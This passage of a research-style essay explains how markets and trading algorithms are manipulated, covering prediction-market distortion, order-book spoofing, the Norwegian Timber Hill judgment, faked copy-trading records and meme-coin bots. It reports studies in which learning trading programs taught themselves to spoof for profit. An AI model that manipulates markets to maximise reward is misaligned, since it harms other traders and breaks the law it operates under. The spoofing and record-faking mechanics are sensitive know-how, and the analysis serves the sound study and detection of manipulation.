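A market can therefore pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still allow profitable round trips. With a single risky asset, Nicolai and Risteska's cautious limit for the funds' combined risky holdings is about 16.5 percent of an average day's trading. In their example of an exchange-traded fund with $600 billion in assets and $5 billion in daily trades, the limit is $825 million, or 0.14 percent of the fund's assets. When the holdings equal a full day's trading, the market fails the test in 66.8 percent of the conditions they simulated. Calm markets are the most exposed because a small swing there causes the largest proportional change in measured volatility.

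### Traders who bet against the manipulator

A manipulator who buys at too high a price gives better-informed traders a chance to profit. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target to a model like Kyle's. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and correct for it, so the average has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part acts like noise trading. It raises informed traders' profits, which gives people more reason to become informed and can make prices more accurate on average.

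Individual manipulations can still succeed. Hanson explains in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* that a purchase raises the price if others suspect the buyer may know something and can't tell how eager the buyer is to manipulate. The gain in accuracy is an average over everything the manipulator might have wanted and everything traders might have known. One reader asked how a real insider could move a market that discounts manipulators. Kyle's model suggests that the insider trades more. A manipulator can also trade more, but loses more money by doing so.

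A commenter on Overcoming Bias quotes the paper's list of assumptions, which includes risk-neutral traders, no budget limits, no trading costs and a single manipulator whose strength of desire to move the price is common knowledge. Followers who share one simple rule undermine this model because they trade in the same direction as the manipulator, have no estimate of how strong that desire is, and only copy, so better rewards for research don't affect them. Other traders have to correct the price, and they need enough money to outweigh both the manipulator and its followers.

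In the model in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), the lasting price error equals the manipulator's share of the market's capital, ρ, times the gap, Δ, between the manipulator's valuation of a share and its true value. A manipulator with 10 percent of the capital who values a 50-cent share at 60 cents therefore moves the price by 1 cent. In the paper's simulations, a single large bettor needed about 40 percent of the capital to cause a meaningful error, and well-informed bettors profited from the distortion, as Hanson and Oprea would expect.

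That is reassuring only while the other bettors think for themselves. Smart and colleagues also let bettors give some weight *h* to the market price when they form their own valuations. If bettors otherwise judge correctly and adjust at once, the same balance of orders gives:

price error = ρΔ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − *h*)]

With *h* = 0.5, the manipulator with 10 percent of the capital moves the price by 1.8 cents. With *h* = 0.9, it moves the price by 5.3 cents, and if everyone else adopts the market price, it moves the price by the full 10 cents. In the simulations, weak or moderate herding had little effect on how quickly prices recovered, but complete herding slowed the recovery and made prices oscillate.

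### What happened in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long such distortions last on Manifold, a prediction market site with around 10,000 active users. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

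| Time after the bets | Price gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| At once | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months, even though bots looking for mispriced shares did much of the trading on Manifold. By contrast, in a 1998 racetrack experiment by Colin Camerer that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the effect of large bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. Camerer canceled those bets before the race, and regular racegoers may have broadly agreed on the odds beforehand.

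Prices recovered faster in markets with more independent information. Where the forecasting site Metaculus covered the same question, prices went 47 percent of the way back in a week, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, although this difference is only marginally significant. Prices went 33 percent of the way back in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17 percent in the others. These comparisons aren't randomized, but they match Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which the price doesn't recover at all if traders fully adopt it as their own estimate.

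Users traded mainly for status and charitable donations, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved prices by 4 points. The initial gap of 8 points shrank, perhaps faster than before, but prices in the "yes" group remained higher on every day they measured. The average bet was $15.72 and the largest was $175. Most of that money wasn't lost, since the shares kept their value. If a market started at a fair price near 50 cents, the expected loss on an average bet would be about 60 cents.

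The experiment counts against the older view that other traders quickly undo any manipulation. It doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, because traders had no particular reason to expect a manipulator and Rasooly and Rozzi measured the effects of individual bets, not average accuracy. The average market in the main experiment had only 27 traders, and a manipulator would rarely have much to gain from moving the price in a market that small unless somebody outside it relied on that price. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect, though nobody has tested it, that a push of the same size might last longer in very large markets, since it would be more expensive to undo and might look better informed.

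Laboratory results are mixed on whether manipulators can fool people who rely on prices. Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) found in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* that manipulators did not make observers' forecasts less accurate. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave manipulators ample funds, and the manipulators made prices uninformative and misled forecasters. The difference in funding fits the formula from Smart and colleagues. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) found in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* that managers who only suspected manipulation also chose worse policies, because they made too little use of accurate prices.

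### Signals that cost more to fake

Followers would be safer if they relied on signals that are unprofitable to fake. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out the condition for this. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe are productive and 1 to everyone else, and a unit of education costs productive workers ½ and unproductive workers 1. If employers require 1.5 units for the higher wage, productive workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their wage by 1. Unproductive workers don't, because the same raise would cost them 1.5. Employers can then identify productive workers by their education, even if the education teaches nothing. A signal that costs everyone the same can't separate the two groups in this way, however expensive it is.

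A completed trade has this property. In the prediction market with 1,000 shares of each kind, the manipulator's purchase costs $5 on average, while a buyer who knows that the event has a 70 percent chance would expect to make $35 on the same purchase. The other common signals are easier to fake, and the table ranks them from hardest to easiest. The ranking is based on how each signal works, because the actual prices of fakes vary.

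| Signal | Extra cost to someone who doesn't believe in it | How a manipulator avoids the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trade with a stranger | Expected loss from paying the wrong price | Trades with an accomplice |
| Citation in a refereed paper | Writing and publishing a paper with no other purpose | Adds citations to a paper that would exist anyway |
| Rating that requires a purchase | Price of an unwanted item | Is the seller, and gets most of the money back |
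| Unfilled order | Risk that someone accepts it | Cancels in time, as in spoofing |
| Download, or rating open to anyone | Almost none | Has nothing to avoid |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. A rating that requires buying a car is harder to fake than a citation in a journal that accepts everything. An order that must stay open for an hour is nearly as risky as a trade, but an order that its owner can withdraw within milliseconds is hardly a better signal than a download.

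Even the signal that is hardest to fake is reliable only while faking it costs more than it earns. In Spence's example, if the wage gap grew tenfold, requiring 1.5 units of education would no longer keep unproductive workers out of the higher-paid group. Every program that starts copying a trader's purchases increases what a fake purchase can earn, usually without increasing its cost, so a trade not worth faking for ten followers may be worth faking for ten thousand.

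## Fake orders aimed at trading algorithms

Many trading programs use unfilled orders to predict the price, although these orders are among the easier signals to fake. The programs read them from the *order book*, an exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and traders often take their midpoint as the current price.

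A common way to summarize the book is its imbalance:

*I* = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*)

*B* is the quantity people are offering to buy, and *A* is the quantity they are offering to sell. With 300 shares on each side, *I* is 0. If someone then displays orders to buy another 600 shares, *B* rises to 900 and *I* to 0.5. Some programs count only the orders at the best bid and ask, while others include several price levels.

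### Why programs read the book

If every order is sincere, a program is right to use the imbalance. When buyers want 900 shares and sellers offer only 300, impatient traders will probably use up the sell orders first, and the price will rise. The orders also reveal something about what traders think the share is worth. Gould and Bonart studied ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found a statistically significant relationship between the imbalance and the direction of the next price move, according to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020).

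Suppose an imbalance of at least 0.5 comes before 30 percent of price rises and 10 percent of price falls. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a program that starts from even odds and sees such an imbalance should put the chance of a rise at 75 percent. Fake orders weaken this evidence just as fake buyers weaken the evidence from a purchase. If they create such an imbalance in a fifth of the cases where none would otherwise have appeared, whether the price is about to rise or fall, the chance of a rise after an imbalance is only 61 percent.

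*Spoofing* means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to sell places large buy orders, usually a little below the best bid, where other people's orders would be filled first. Trading algorithms that read the order book expect the price to rise and bid more. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the fake orders. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an alleged case that lasted 0.6 seconds. It also describes the best-known prosecution, in which American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao of placing about $200 million in orders before the "Flash Crash" of May 2010 and changing them 19,000 times before canceling them. Later research has cast doubt on whether Sarao's orders caused the crash.

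The main risk to a spoofer is that somebody accepts the fake order. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who wants two shares, one on offer at $10 and the other at $11. Buying both now costs $21. All prices are about to move up or down by $1, so buying after the move costs an average of 19 + 4*p* dollars, where *p* is the chance of a rise. At *p* = 0.5, this is also $21. While waiting, the buyer can display a fake offer to sell one share. If this reduces *p* to 0.4, the average cost falls to $20.60, plus $1 times the chance that someone accepts the fake offer and the buyer has to replace the share. Spoofing therefore lowers the average cost only if the chance of acceptance is below 40 percent.

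In the general version of this model, spoofing is more attractive when prices respond strongly to the imbalance, when the spoofer wants to trade a lot relative to the size of the book, and when the two sides start out roughly equal. Adding 600 buy orders to a book with 300 shares on each side raises *I* from 0 to 0.5, but adding them to a book with 2,100 shares on the buy side and 300 on the sell side raises it only from 0.75 to 0.8.

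Some evidence about spoofers' targets comes from Lee, Eom and Park, who could follow individual accounts on the Korean stock exchange. According to Tao and colleagues' summary of the study, spoofing was profitable there, and spoofers preferred volatile, low-priced shares in small companies with less transparent management.

### What spoofing does to a simulated market

A simulation can run the same market with and without a spoofer, which no real exchange can do. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates a market for one asset with either 28 or 65 traders, each with imperfect information about its value. Some traders use only this information, while others also use recent orders in the order book to estimate how likely an offer at each price is to succeed.

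Suppose a seller remembers six signs that a given asking price would succeed, such as bids at or above that price, and four offers that failed. The seller estimates a 60 percent chance of success. Ten fake bids at that price raise the estimate to 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, so the seller can ask for more. Buyers also see bids going unfilled and conclude that they must offer more.

Wang and Wellman let the traders choose among eleven strategies and looked for combinations in which nobody would gain by switching. They tested nine environments, which differed in how much the asset's value fluctuated and how good the traders' own information was. Without spoofing, some traders read the order book in every case except two environments with 28 traders, large fluctuations in value, and fairly good private information. Reading the book generally brought prices closer to the asset's true value and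 increased the traders' combined gains. In two environments with 65 traders and very poor private information, however, the combined gains could be higher when nobody read it.

The spoofer then kept a fake order for 200 units just below the best bid, in a book that held an average of 12 or 30 units on each side. Prices rose in every environment with book readers, and rose more in the smaller market. Where book readers were the majority, the distortion grew for much of the trading period, because each reader's higher bid seemed to confirm the others' mistake. Where most traders ignored the book, those traders partly corrected the distortion. Overall, prices became less accurate. The readers lost money, and the traders who ignored the book gained less than the readers lost.

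When traders could change strategy in response to the spoofer, fewer of them read the order book, but in most environments some still did, so the spoofer could still fool them. Reading the book seems to have been sensible, since markets with book readers generally produced larger combined gains than markets without them, even under spoofing. A trader who ignores the book is immune to spoofing but loses the information in other traders' sincere orders.

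The spoofer earned little from its fake orders. Wang and Wellman had it buy below the asset's long-run average value and sell above it. Spoofing raised its earnings from 201.8 to 206.1 in the 28-trader markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the 65-trader markets. The model's assumptions also favor the spoofer, which can always cancel its fake orders before anyone fills them.

### Who pays and who gains

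*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulated a larger market with 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 value traders who bought when the price was below their valuation and sold when it was above, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Over 1,160 simulated days with various settings, spoofing hurt the fast traders and helped the other two groups. The fast trader with the quickest connection to the exchange was hurt least.

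Byrd then compared two traders that followed fixed rules, one honest and one that spoofed. The table shows the average daily profit per trader in dollars.

| Trader | With the honest trader | With the spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trader or spoofer | 517 | 48,627 |
| Fastest book reader | 1,985 | −14,827 |
| Each of the other nine book readers | −1,654 | −158,853 |
| Each value trader | −30 | 531 |
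| Each random trader | 55 | 2,261 |

The ten book readers together lost about $1.44 million a day to spoofing, of which the spoofer collected only about 3 percent. The random traders received 78 percent and the value traders 18 percent. These two groups probably gained because spoofing led the book readers to buy too high and sell too low, which benefited whoever was on the other side. Byrd suggests that they gained because the book readers could no longer exploit them, but that can't be the main reason, since the book readers as a group lost money even without spoofing.

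The losses in Byrd's simulation are unrealistically large because the traders who read the order book keep to their strategy however much they lose. A real firm would switch its program off, probably on the first day. Wang and Wellman's traders can respond, and the results are milder. In both simulations, the traders who use the order book lose, as expected, because spoofing only works on them.

In another experiment, Byrd replaced the spoofer with a program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal. The program could buy, sell, place orders slightly below the current price, cancel them, or do nothing, and it learned to spoof. At four of the six order sizes tested, it earned more than the spoofers Byrd had written by hand. It also had occasional catastrophic losses, probably when someone filled its fake orders.

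Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, also describe learning algorithms that manipulate the order book unintentionally. Each action is harmless alone, but the algorithm takes them in a sequence that manipulates the book. Cartea et al. conclude that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to algorithms learning this behavior.

Such programs don't fit the definition of a staged signal well, because it depends on what the producer wants and believes. Byrd's program had estimates of how much each action would earn, but no beliefs about the share or other traders. Its orders may therefore not have been staged signals, though they cost the book readers just as much. A firm that noticed what the program was doing and left it running would fit the definition more clearly.

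Language models given ordinary trading tasks have so far behaved differently. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their rules for detecting misconduct raised some alerts, but in every case an agent had accidentally traded with itself. When they asked Sonnet to design spoofing strategies, it refused in all 240 rounds. Unlike Byrd's program, neither model was learning from its profits, so these results don't show what a language model would do after extensive training to make money.

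### How far real prices respond

The designers of the simulated markets choose how many book readers to include. To estimate the response in a real market, Nandi and colleagues used data on five Nasdaq stocks from June 21, 2012. They measured how well the imbalance across the three best price levels on each side predicted the change in the midpoint over the next second. They expressed this change in half-spreads (half the gap between the best bid and ask).

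An increase of 1 in the imbalance predicted a rise of 0.48 half-spreads for Microsoft, 0.35 for Intel, and at most 0.03 for Apple, Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Intel traded at around $30 and usually had a spread of one cent, the smallest possible. The other three traded at hundreds of dollars and had spreads of several cents.

These price movements are small. A rise in Microsoft's imbalance from 0 to 0.5 predicted a price change of about 0.24 half-spreads, or 0.12 cents a share, which would be worth $12 to someone selling 10,000 shares. Over ten seconds, the predicted change was about four times as large, or roughly $50 for the same sale. A spoofer would have to repeat the trick many times to earn much, and each time, someone might fill the fake orders or notice the pattern.

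The contrast between the two groups of stocks comes mostly from the unit of measurement. In cents, the one-second response ranged only from 0.13 for Apple to 0.24 for Microsoft. The prices of the expensive stocks also responded to the imbalance, but the response was tiny compared with their spreads, so trading on it would have been much less worthwhile for anyone who had to pay the spread.

The estimates also can't show how a fake order would affect the price, because a fake order adds to the imbalance without adding any demand. When many people really want to buy, their orders fill the order book and their purchases push up the price, so the imbalance would predict price rises even if nobody looked at it.

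Nandi and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of displaying fake orders in ABIDES, a market simulator in which prices move only when one of its 1,116 trading agents acts. Orders displayed just behind the best price moved the midpoint by about 0.1 half-spreads after one second and 0.5 after five. Increasing the displayed size from two to six times the book's normal depth made almost no difference. But the agents also filled some of these orders, which can move the price even if no agent reads the book. When the researchers displayed orders five ticks away, where agents hardly ever filled them, the effect was 0.01 half-spreads after one second and 0.16 after five. These smaller figures are probably a better estimate of how far fake orders move prices by misleading programs that read the book, although those programs may also pay less attention to distant orders.

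In the study's simulator, even spoofing strategies selected by a computer search lost money overall. The price response only reduced the cost of trading. Under these conditions, spoofing would make sense mainly for someone who has to trade anyway, like the buyer of two shares, or who has a larger stake elsewhere.

Cryptocurrency exchanges may be easier targets. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network on bitcoin and ether orders at Coinbase, an American exchange, to predict price changes over the next second. They then tested how adding an order would change the prediction, depending on the order's size and distance from the best price. Larger and closer orders had more effect, and orders of at least $50,000 within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price had the most.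 Large bitcoin orders also shifted the predictions for ether, while ether orders had a weaker and less regular effect on bitcoin. A trader may therefore be able to manipulate one market by placing fake orders in another.

Fabre and Challet next calculated whether a spoofer could have expected to profit from each of about 88 million orders placed over four days, after allowing for fees and the risk of someone filling the order. They found that a spoofer could have expected a profit from 7 percent of all orders and 31 percent of those worth at least $4,500. These percentages don't measure how many orders were fake, because the data don't identify traders and an honest order can have the same size and position as a fake one. Larger price moves followed the suspicious orders, which Fabre and Challet regard as supporting evidence, but their method selects orders partly because it predicts such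 moves.

Almost none of the suspicious orders were at the best price, where someone would probably fill them. Fabre and Challet therefore think the imbalance at the best bid and ask is a poor measure for detecting spoofing. For the same reason, a program that read only the best prices would be harder to fool, but it would also predict less well. For Microsoft and Intel, the best prices alone gave a response only about half as strong as the three best levels together.

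### The Timber Hill case

Real trades can also mislead a program. In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders made money from an automated dealer in this way, as described in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Høyesterett).

Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, had a program that offered to buy and sell several thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange throughout the day to profit from the spread. The program raised both prices after someone bought from it and lowered them after someone sold to it. A careful dealer does much the same, because a customer may know something the dealer doesn't. But Timber Hill's program moved its prices as much after a tiny trade as after a large one.

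The two traders, who didn't know each other, each noticed this by watching the market. Each would buy a large block of shares from the program, make several small purchases to push up its prices, and sell everything back to it. They also did the reverse, starting with a sale. The sequence usually took a few minutes.

Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and each trade moves both prices up or down by half a krone. A trader buys 5,000 shares for 500,000 kroner, then makes four purchases of 10 shares each for another 4,050 kroner. These trades raise the program's buying price to 101.50. If it buys back half of the shares at that price and the other half at 101, the trader receives 510,300 kroner, a profit of 6,250. Without the four small purchases, the trader would have lost money on the spread. The program's price response was not proportional to the size of the trade, which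 is the kind of flaw that Huberman and Stanzl's result rules out.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances and the other with 30. Their gross profits were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, an average of 5,000 to 6,000 kroner per instance. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on March 14, 2008, the exchange temporarily halted trading in one of the shares.

The Oslo District Court convicted both traders of market manipulation on October 12, 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to forfeit 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeals court acquitted them a year later, and on May 2, 2012, Norway's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

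The case is hard because the trades were real. The traders paid for every share, could lose money and sometimes did, and made no false statements. Yet the small purchases fit the definition of a staged signal, because the traders made them only to get the program to respond as if the shares had become more valuable, which they had no reason to believe.

All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on misleading signals. Judge Webster wrote for the majority that ordinary speculators try to profit from price swings, but these two had created the swings. The majority nevertheless acquitted them, "under doubt", because it read the law as permitting some conduct that fit its wording but that lawmakers had not meant to punish. Expert witnesses and others in the industry considered the traders' behavior acceptable. The traders had acted openly and on a small scale, and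 their success had led Timber Hill to correct its program. The majority was also reluctant to use criminal law to stop investors from adapting to a program's predictable behavior, since a firm might knowingly accept some losses of this kind because a better program would cost more.

The experts argued that the trades had misled the program but were unlikely to mislead other traders. The two traders had usually bought only part of what Timber Hill was offering at its lowest price, so anyone watching could see that shares were still available at that price and had little reason to expect a higher one.

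Judge Tønder, dissenting, thought it important that the victim was a program. A human dealer would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program repeated its mistake for months and the market kept showing artificial prices. The trading may also have affected others besides Timber Hill. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares affected the bank's products. Tønder rejected the argument that the traders had done the market a service by exposing the flaw, because they exploited it until they were caught when they could have reported it to the regulator.

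The majority also considered a well-known investor who sells to imitators. Høyesterett said that opinions might differ on the ethics, but that punishing such an investor was out of the question unless the investor had also misled people in some other way.

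## Staged trades aimed at programs that copy a chosen trader

A well-known investor who sells to imitators relies on buyers who act quickly and don't ask why, and software can now fill that role. *Copy trading* means automatically repeating the trades of a chosen account. GMGN, a site that tracks cryptocurrency trades, offers it as a one-click feature (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*). AI agents can do it with add-ons such as skills.sh's *polymarket copytrading*, which copies a list of accounts on the prediction market Polymarket, by default with up to $50 per position. Automated trading is common on Polymarket. Bitquery (2026), a blockchain data company, counted 12,685 accounts that place orders around the clock and make 63 percent of all trades, although not all of them copy other traders.

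A program that copies one account responds only to that account's trades, so other people's trades don't weaken the effect of staged ones. A spoofer's fake orders, by contrast, have to stand out among sincere ones, because a program that reads the order book responds to everyone's orders. The user of a copying program relies on the chosen account's reputation, so a manipulator needs only one convincing trading record.

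### How to manufacture a good record

Polymarket and many cryptocurrency markets record trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up every trade that a *wallet*, or blockchain account, has made. The blockchain doesn't show who owns the wallet or which other wallets the same person owns. A manipulator can therefore make different bets from many wallets and advertise only the luckiest.

Suppose a manipulator puts $10 into each of 1,024 wallets and finds an even-money bet with no fees. The manipulator bets everything in half of the wallets on "yes" and everything in the other half on "no", so 512 wallets double in value and the others are empty. The manipulator repeats this with the winning wallets until only one is left. That wallet has won all ten of its bets and turned $10 into $10,240. The manipulator has as much money as at the start and has shown no skill. With a 1 percent fee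 on every bet, this winning record would cost about $980.

Accounts that one party runs and makes look independent are called *Sybil identities*. A manipulator might not need them, because large markets produce lucky records by chance. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) examined 1,541,104 Polymarket wallets. If each had made ten even-money bets at random, about 1,500 would have won all ten. In the actual data, about 69 percent of wallets had lost money, and the top 1 percent had made 89 percent of all the gains.

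Simple rules for finding skilled traders also select many lucky ones. To choose candidates for further study, Jia and Sun required a wallet to have bet on at least 20 events in 180 days, won at least 65 percent of those bets, and gained at least 1.2 times as much as it lost, with similar conditions for the last 90 days. Someone who places 20 equal, random bets at even odds has a 13 percent chance of meeting the 180-day conditions. Someone who instead buys shares at a fair price of 90 cents has a 27 percent chance of losing exactly once in 20 bets, a record that easily meets those conditions.

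Jia and Sun warn that these thresholds don't establish skill, and they add statistical tests that account for the number of wallets compared and for links between events. In their simulations, ignoring those links raised the share of false discoveries from below 1 percent to between 12.5 and 39.4 percent. Such tests make a record harder, but not impossible, to fake. Under the simplest correction for comparing 1,101 wallets, the number Jia and Sun tested, a wallet passes only if luck would produce its record less than once in 22,000 tries. Ten straight wins at even odds are too few, but fifteen are enough. The manipulator could produce a wallet with fifteen by spreading the same $10,240 across 32,768 wallets, if the market accepts bets of 31 cents.

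Genuine records may not predict future profits well either. Among Jia and Sun's candidates, wallets that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next. But when they left out wallets with no profit or loss in the first week, their best-equipped model ranked wallets only slightly better than chance.

Some trading records can mislead even when nobody has faked them. *In-depth analysis of 27,000 trades by Polymarket's top ten whales* (Frank, 2026) reports that the most profitable account in December 2025 appeared to win 73.7 percent of its bets. That figure covers 4,690 settled bets but leaves out 1,791 worthless ones that the owner had not closed. Counting them reduces the win rate to 53.3 percent. For the second most profitable account, the rate falls from 83.5 to 50.9 percent. Both accounts still made money because their average win was much larger than their average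 loss. A program that used the displayed win rate to choose whom to copy would be relying on a misleading number even if the traders were honest.

### Why the copier pays more

Copying a trader may not be profitable even if the trader's record is accurate. Suppose a new coin trades in a pool that charges no fees and starts with 30 units of currency and 1,000 tokens. Trades follow the constant product rule, which keeps the amount of currency times the number of tokens the same.

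| Step | Tokens in the pool | Currency in the pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 30.00 | |
| Leader buys 100 tokens | 900 | 33.33 | Leader pays 3.33 |
| Copier buys 100 tokens | 800 | 37.50 | Copier pays 4.17 |
| Leader sells 100 tokens | 900 | 33.33 | Leader receives 4.17 |
| Copier sells 100 tokens | 1,000 | 30.00 | Copier receives 3.33 |

The leader gains 25 percent and the copier loses 20 percent, although neither has any information about the coin and its price ends where it began. If five copiers had each bought 100 tokens, the leader would have received 15 for tokens that cost 3.33.

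The order of the sales also matters. If the copier had sold first, both would have broken even, but a program that sells when it sees the leader sell always sells second.

Copiers on such a curve can still profit, but only if other people buy after them. If outsiders buy 100 tokens before the leader sells, the copier breaks even and the leader gains 61 percent. If they buy 200, the copier gains 29 percent and the leader 114 percent.

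Luo and colleagues prove that the copier always does worse than the leader under this rule. If the pool holds *Y* tokens before the leader buys *d* of them, a copier who immediately buys the same number pays *Y*/(*Y* − 2*d*) times as much as the leader. In the example, this is 1,000/800, or 1.25. The copier also receives less for every sale. Luo and colleagues call the resulting gap in returns the imitation penalty. It is small when the trades are small compared with the pool. If the leader and the copier each buy 10 tokens instead of 100, the copier pays only 2 percent more.

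On an order book, the penalty can disappear if other traders post new offers before the copier trades. Jia and Sun tested this with real money on Polymarket in October 2026. Their program made 20 purchases of about $1 each, copying wallets with good records. It paid more than the original trader 13 times, about the same five times, and less twice. The median difference was 1 cent per share.

The program lost $3.04 of the $20.36 it spent. A simulated version made 283 purchases and finished $44.18 ahead, but a single bet on the cryptocurrency ether earned $56.07, and the rest lost $11.89 in total. The live program skipped the ether bet because of a data check. On the 18 trades that both versions made and closed, they lost almost the same amount, so their overall results differed mainly because of which bets they made and how large the bets were. Twenty small purchases are weak evidence of whether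 copying works in general. They also can't show what happens when many programs follow the same wallet, since a $1 order hardly moves the price.

### Manipulative bots in 6,000 meme coins

Meme coins are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, and their prices depend mostly on hype. Pump.fun, the largest site for launching them on the Solana blockchain, sells each new coin along a constant-product curve, which raises the price as people buy. The site suits manipulators because they can create a coin there as well as trade it.

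In the simplest scheme that Luo and colleagues describe, a trader with many copiers creates a coin and immediately buys it at the lowest price. The copiers buy next, and the trader sells to them. But Pump.fun labels the creator's holdings, so a careful copier can see that the creator owns much of the coin and stay away. More sophisticated manipulators buy through new wallets with no visible connection to the creator, so copiers see what appear to be several independent buyers.

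Luo and colleagues looked for four kinds of bot in the trading records of 6,000 coins. Their method relies on blocks, the batches in which a blockchain records transactions. Solana adds a block about every 0.4 seconds.

| Type of bot | What it does | Evidence used to detect it | Performance of coins with the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle bot | Buys through several of the creator's wallets at launch | Another wallet buys in the block that creates the coin | Slightly lower peak returns and faster collapses |
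| Sniper bot | Buys just after someone else launches a coin | A purchase within the next five blocks | Little difference |
| Bump bot | Repeatedly buys and sells the same amount, which moves the coin to the site's front page | Many reversals with little change in the wallet's holdings | Higher peak returns and slower collapses |
| Comment bot | Posts slogans about the coin | A language model flags more than one comment | Higher peak returns and slower collapses |

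About a quarter of the coins had bundled purchases. *Exit Liquidity Machines*, by Pine Analytics, found purchases in the creation block for more than half of new pump.fun coins, perhaps because it covered a different period. Luo and colleagues take such purchases as a sign of coordination because Solana doesn't show pending transactions to the public, which makes it hard for an outsider to buy that quickly. Their test misses creators who spread their purchases over several blocks, so it may understate how often creators hide their holdings.

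Since bundle and sniper bots made little difference to a coin's overall performance, Luo and colleagues conclude that these bots mainly shift profits from slower traders to faster ones. Coins with bump and comment bots performed better, but the reason is less clear. The bots may have attracted buyers, as their operators intended, or the operators may have used them on coins that were already popular.

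Bump bots carry out a form of *wash trading*, which means trading with oneself or accomplices to create the appearance of activity. Bundled purchases hide how much the creator owns, and they also act as staged signals if copiers mistake them for independent demand. The data don't show how many copiers made this mistake, or how many of the creators had a following to exploit.

### A defense with three language-model agents

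Luo and colleagues also built a system for deciding which purchases to copy. When a wallet first buys a coin, the system predicts whether that wallet will eventually make a profit on it. Three agents, all running the language model GPT-4o, examine different evidence:

- The wallet agent checks the trader's past returns, how steady they were, and how many trades they cover.
- The coin agent looks for bots, reads the comments, and examines the price chart for suspiciously regular movements.
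- The timing agent considers the coin's age and the price and size of the purchase.

Each agent sees worked examples of how to reason about its evidence, then answers true or false. The system uses the probability the model assigned to "true" as a measure of confidence. The final prediction is a weighted average of the three probabilities. Luo and colleagues chose the weights on one set of trades and tested the system on later ones. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, before any of these trades, so they can't include the outcomes.

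The wallets the system selected earned an average of 14 percent per coin. Simulated copiers, who immediately repeated each trade in the same size, earned 3 percent, so the imitation penalty removed most of the return. Copiers guided by the conventional statistical models lost money on average, even though one of those models, XGBoost, ranked wallets slightly better than the system did. A model can be better at separating winners from losers and still pick wallets whose profits are too small to cover the penalty.

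The 3 percent margin is small. Copiers lost 6.7 percent without the wallet agent and 5.9 percent without the coin agent. Without the timing agent, they still gained 1.2 percent.

All of this was tested on past data, so manipulators had no chance to respond. The system's most valuable agent relies on a wallet's record, which a manipulator can manufacture. The tests a wallet must pass are now public, including the requirement that average returns be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which about one unskilled wallet in 20 should pass by luck. One worked example treats a bump bot as weakly favorable, on the reasoning that visibility supports the price. That may have been profitable in the historical data, but it gives manipulators a reason to use such bots. A fair test would let someone who knows the system's rules create wallets and coins designed to beat it.

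### Copying suspected insiders

On Polymarket, some traders look for wallets that seem to have inside information. Their reasoning has some support. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets in military markets, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less, succeeded 52 percent of the time. If the prices were right, no more than about 35 percent should have succeeded. Someone who could buy at 35 cents and win 52 percent of the time would earn an average return of 49 percent. But many of these bets probably concern the same few events, so the 52 percent figure is less certain than the number of bets suggests.

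The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's next study, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), covered 78,496 long-shot bets from 12,355 wallets. It labeled 556 wallets "Orcas" because they specialized in one or two kinds of market and won at least 75 percent of their long-shot bets. Of these, 152 were active in military markets and had won more than $8 million in total.

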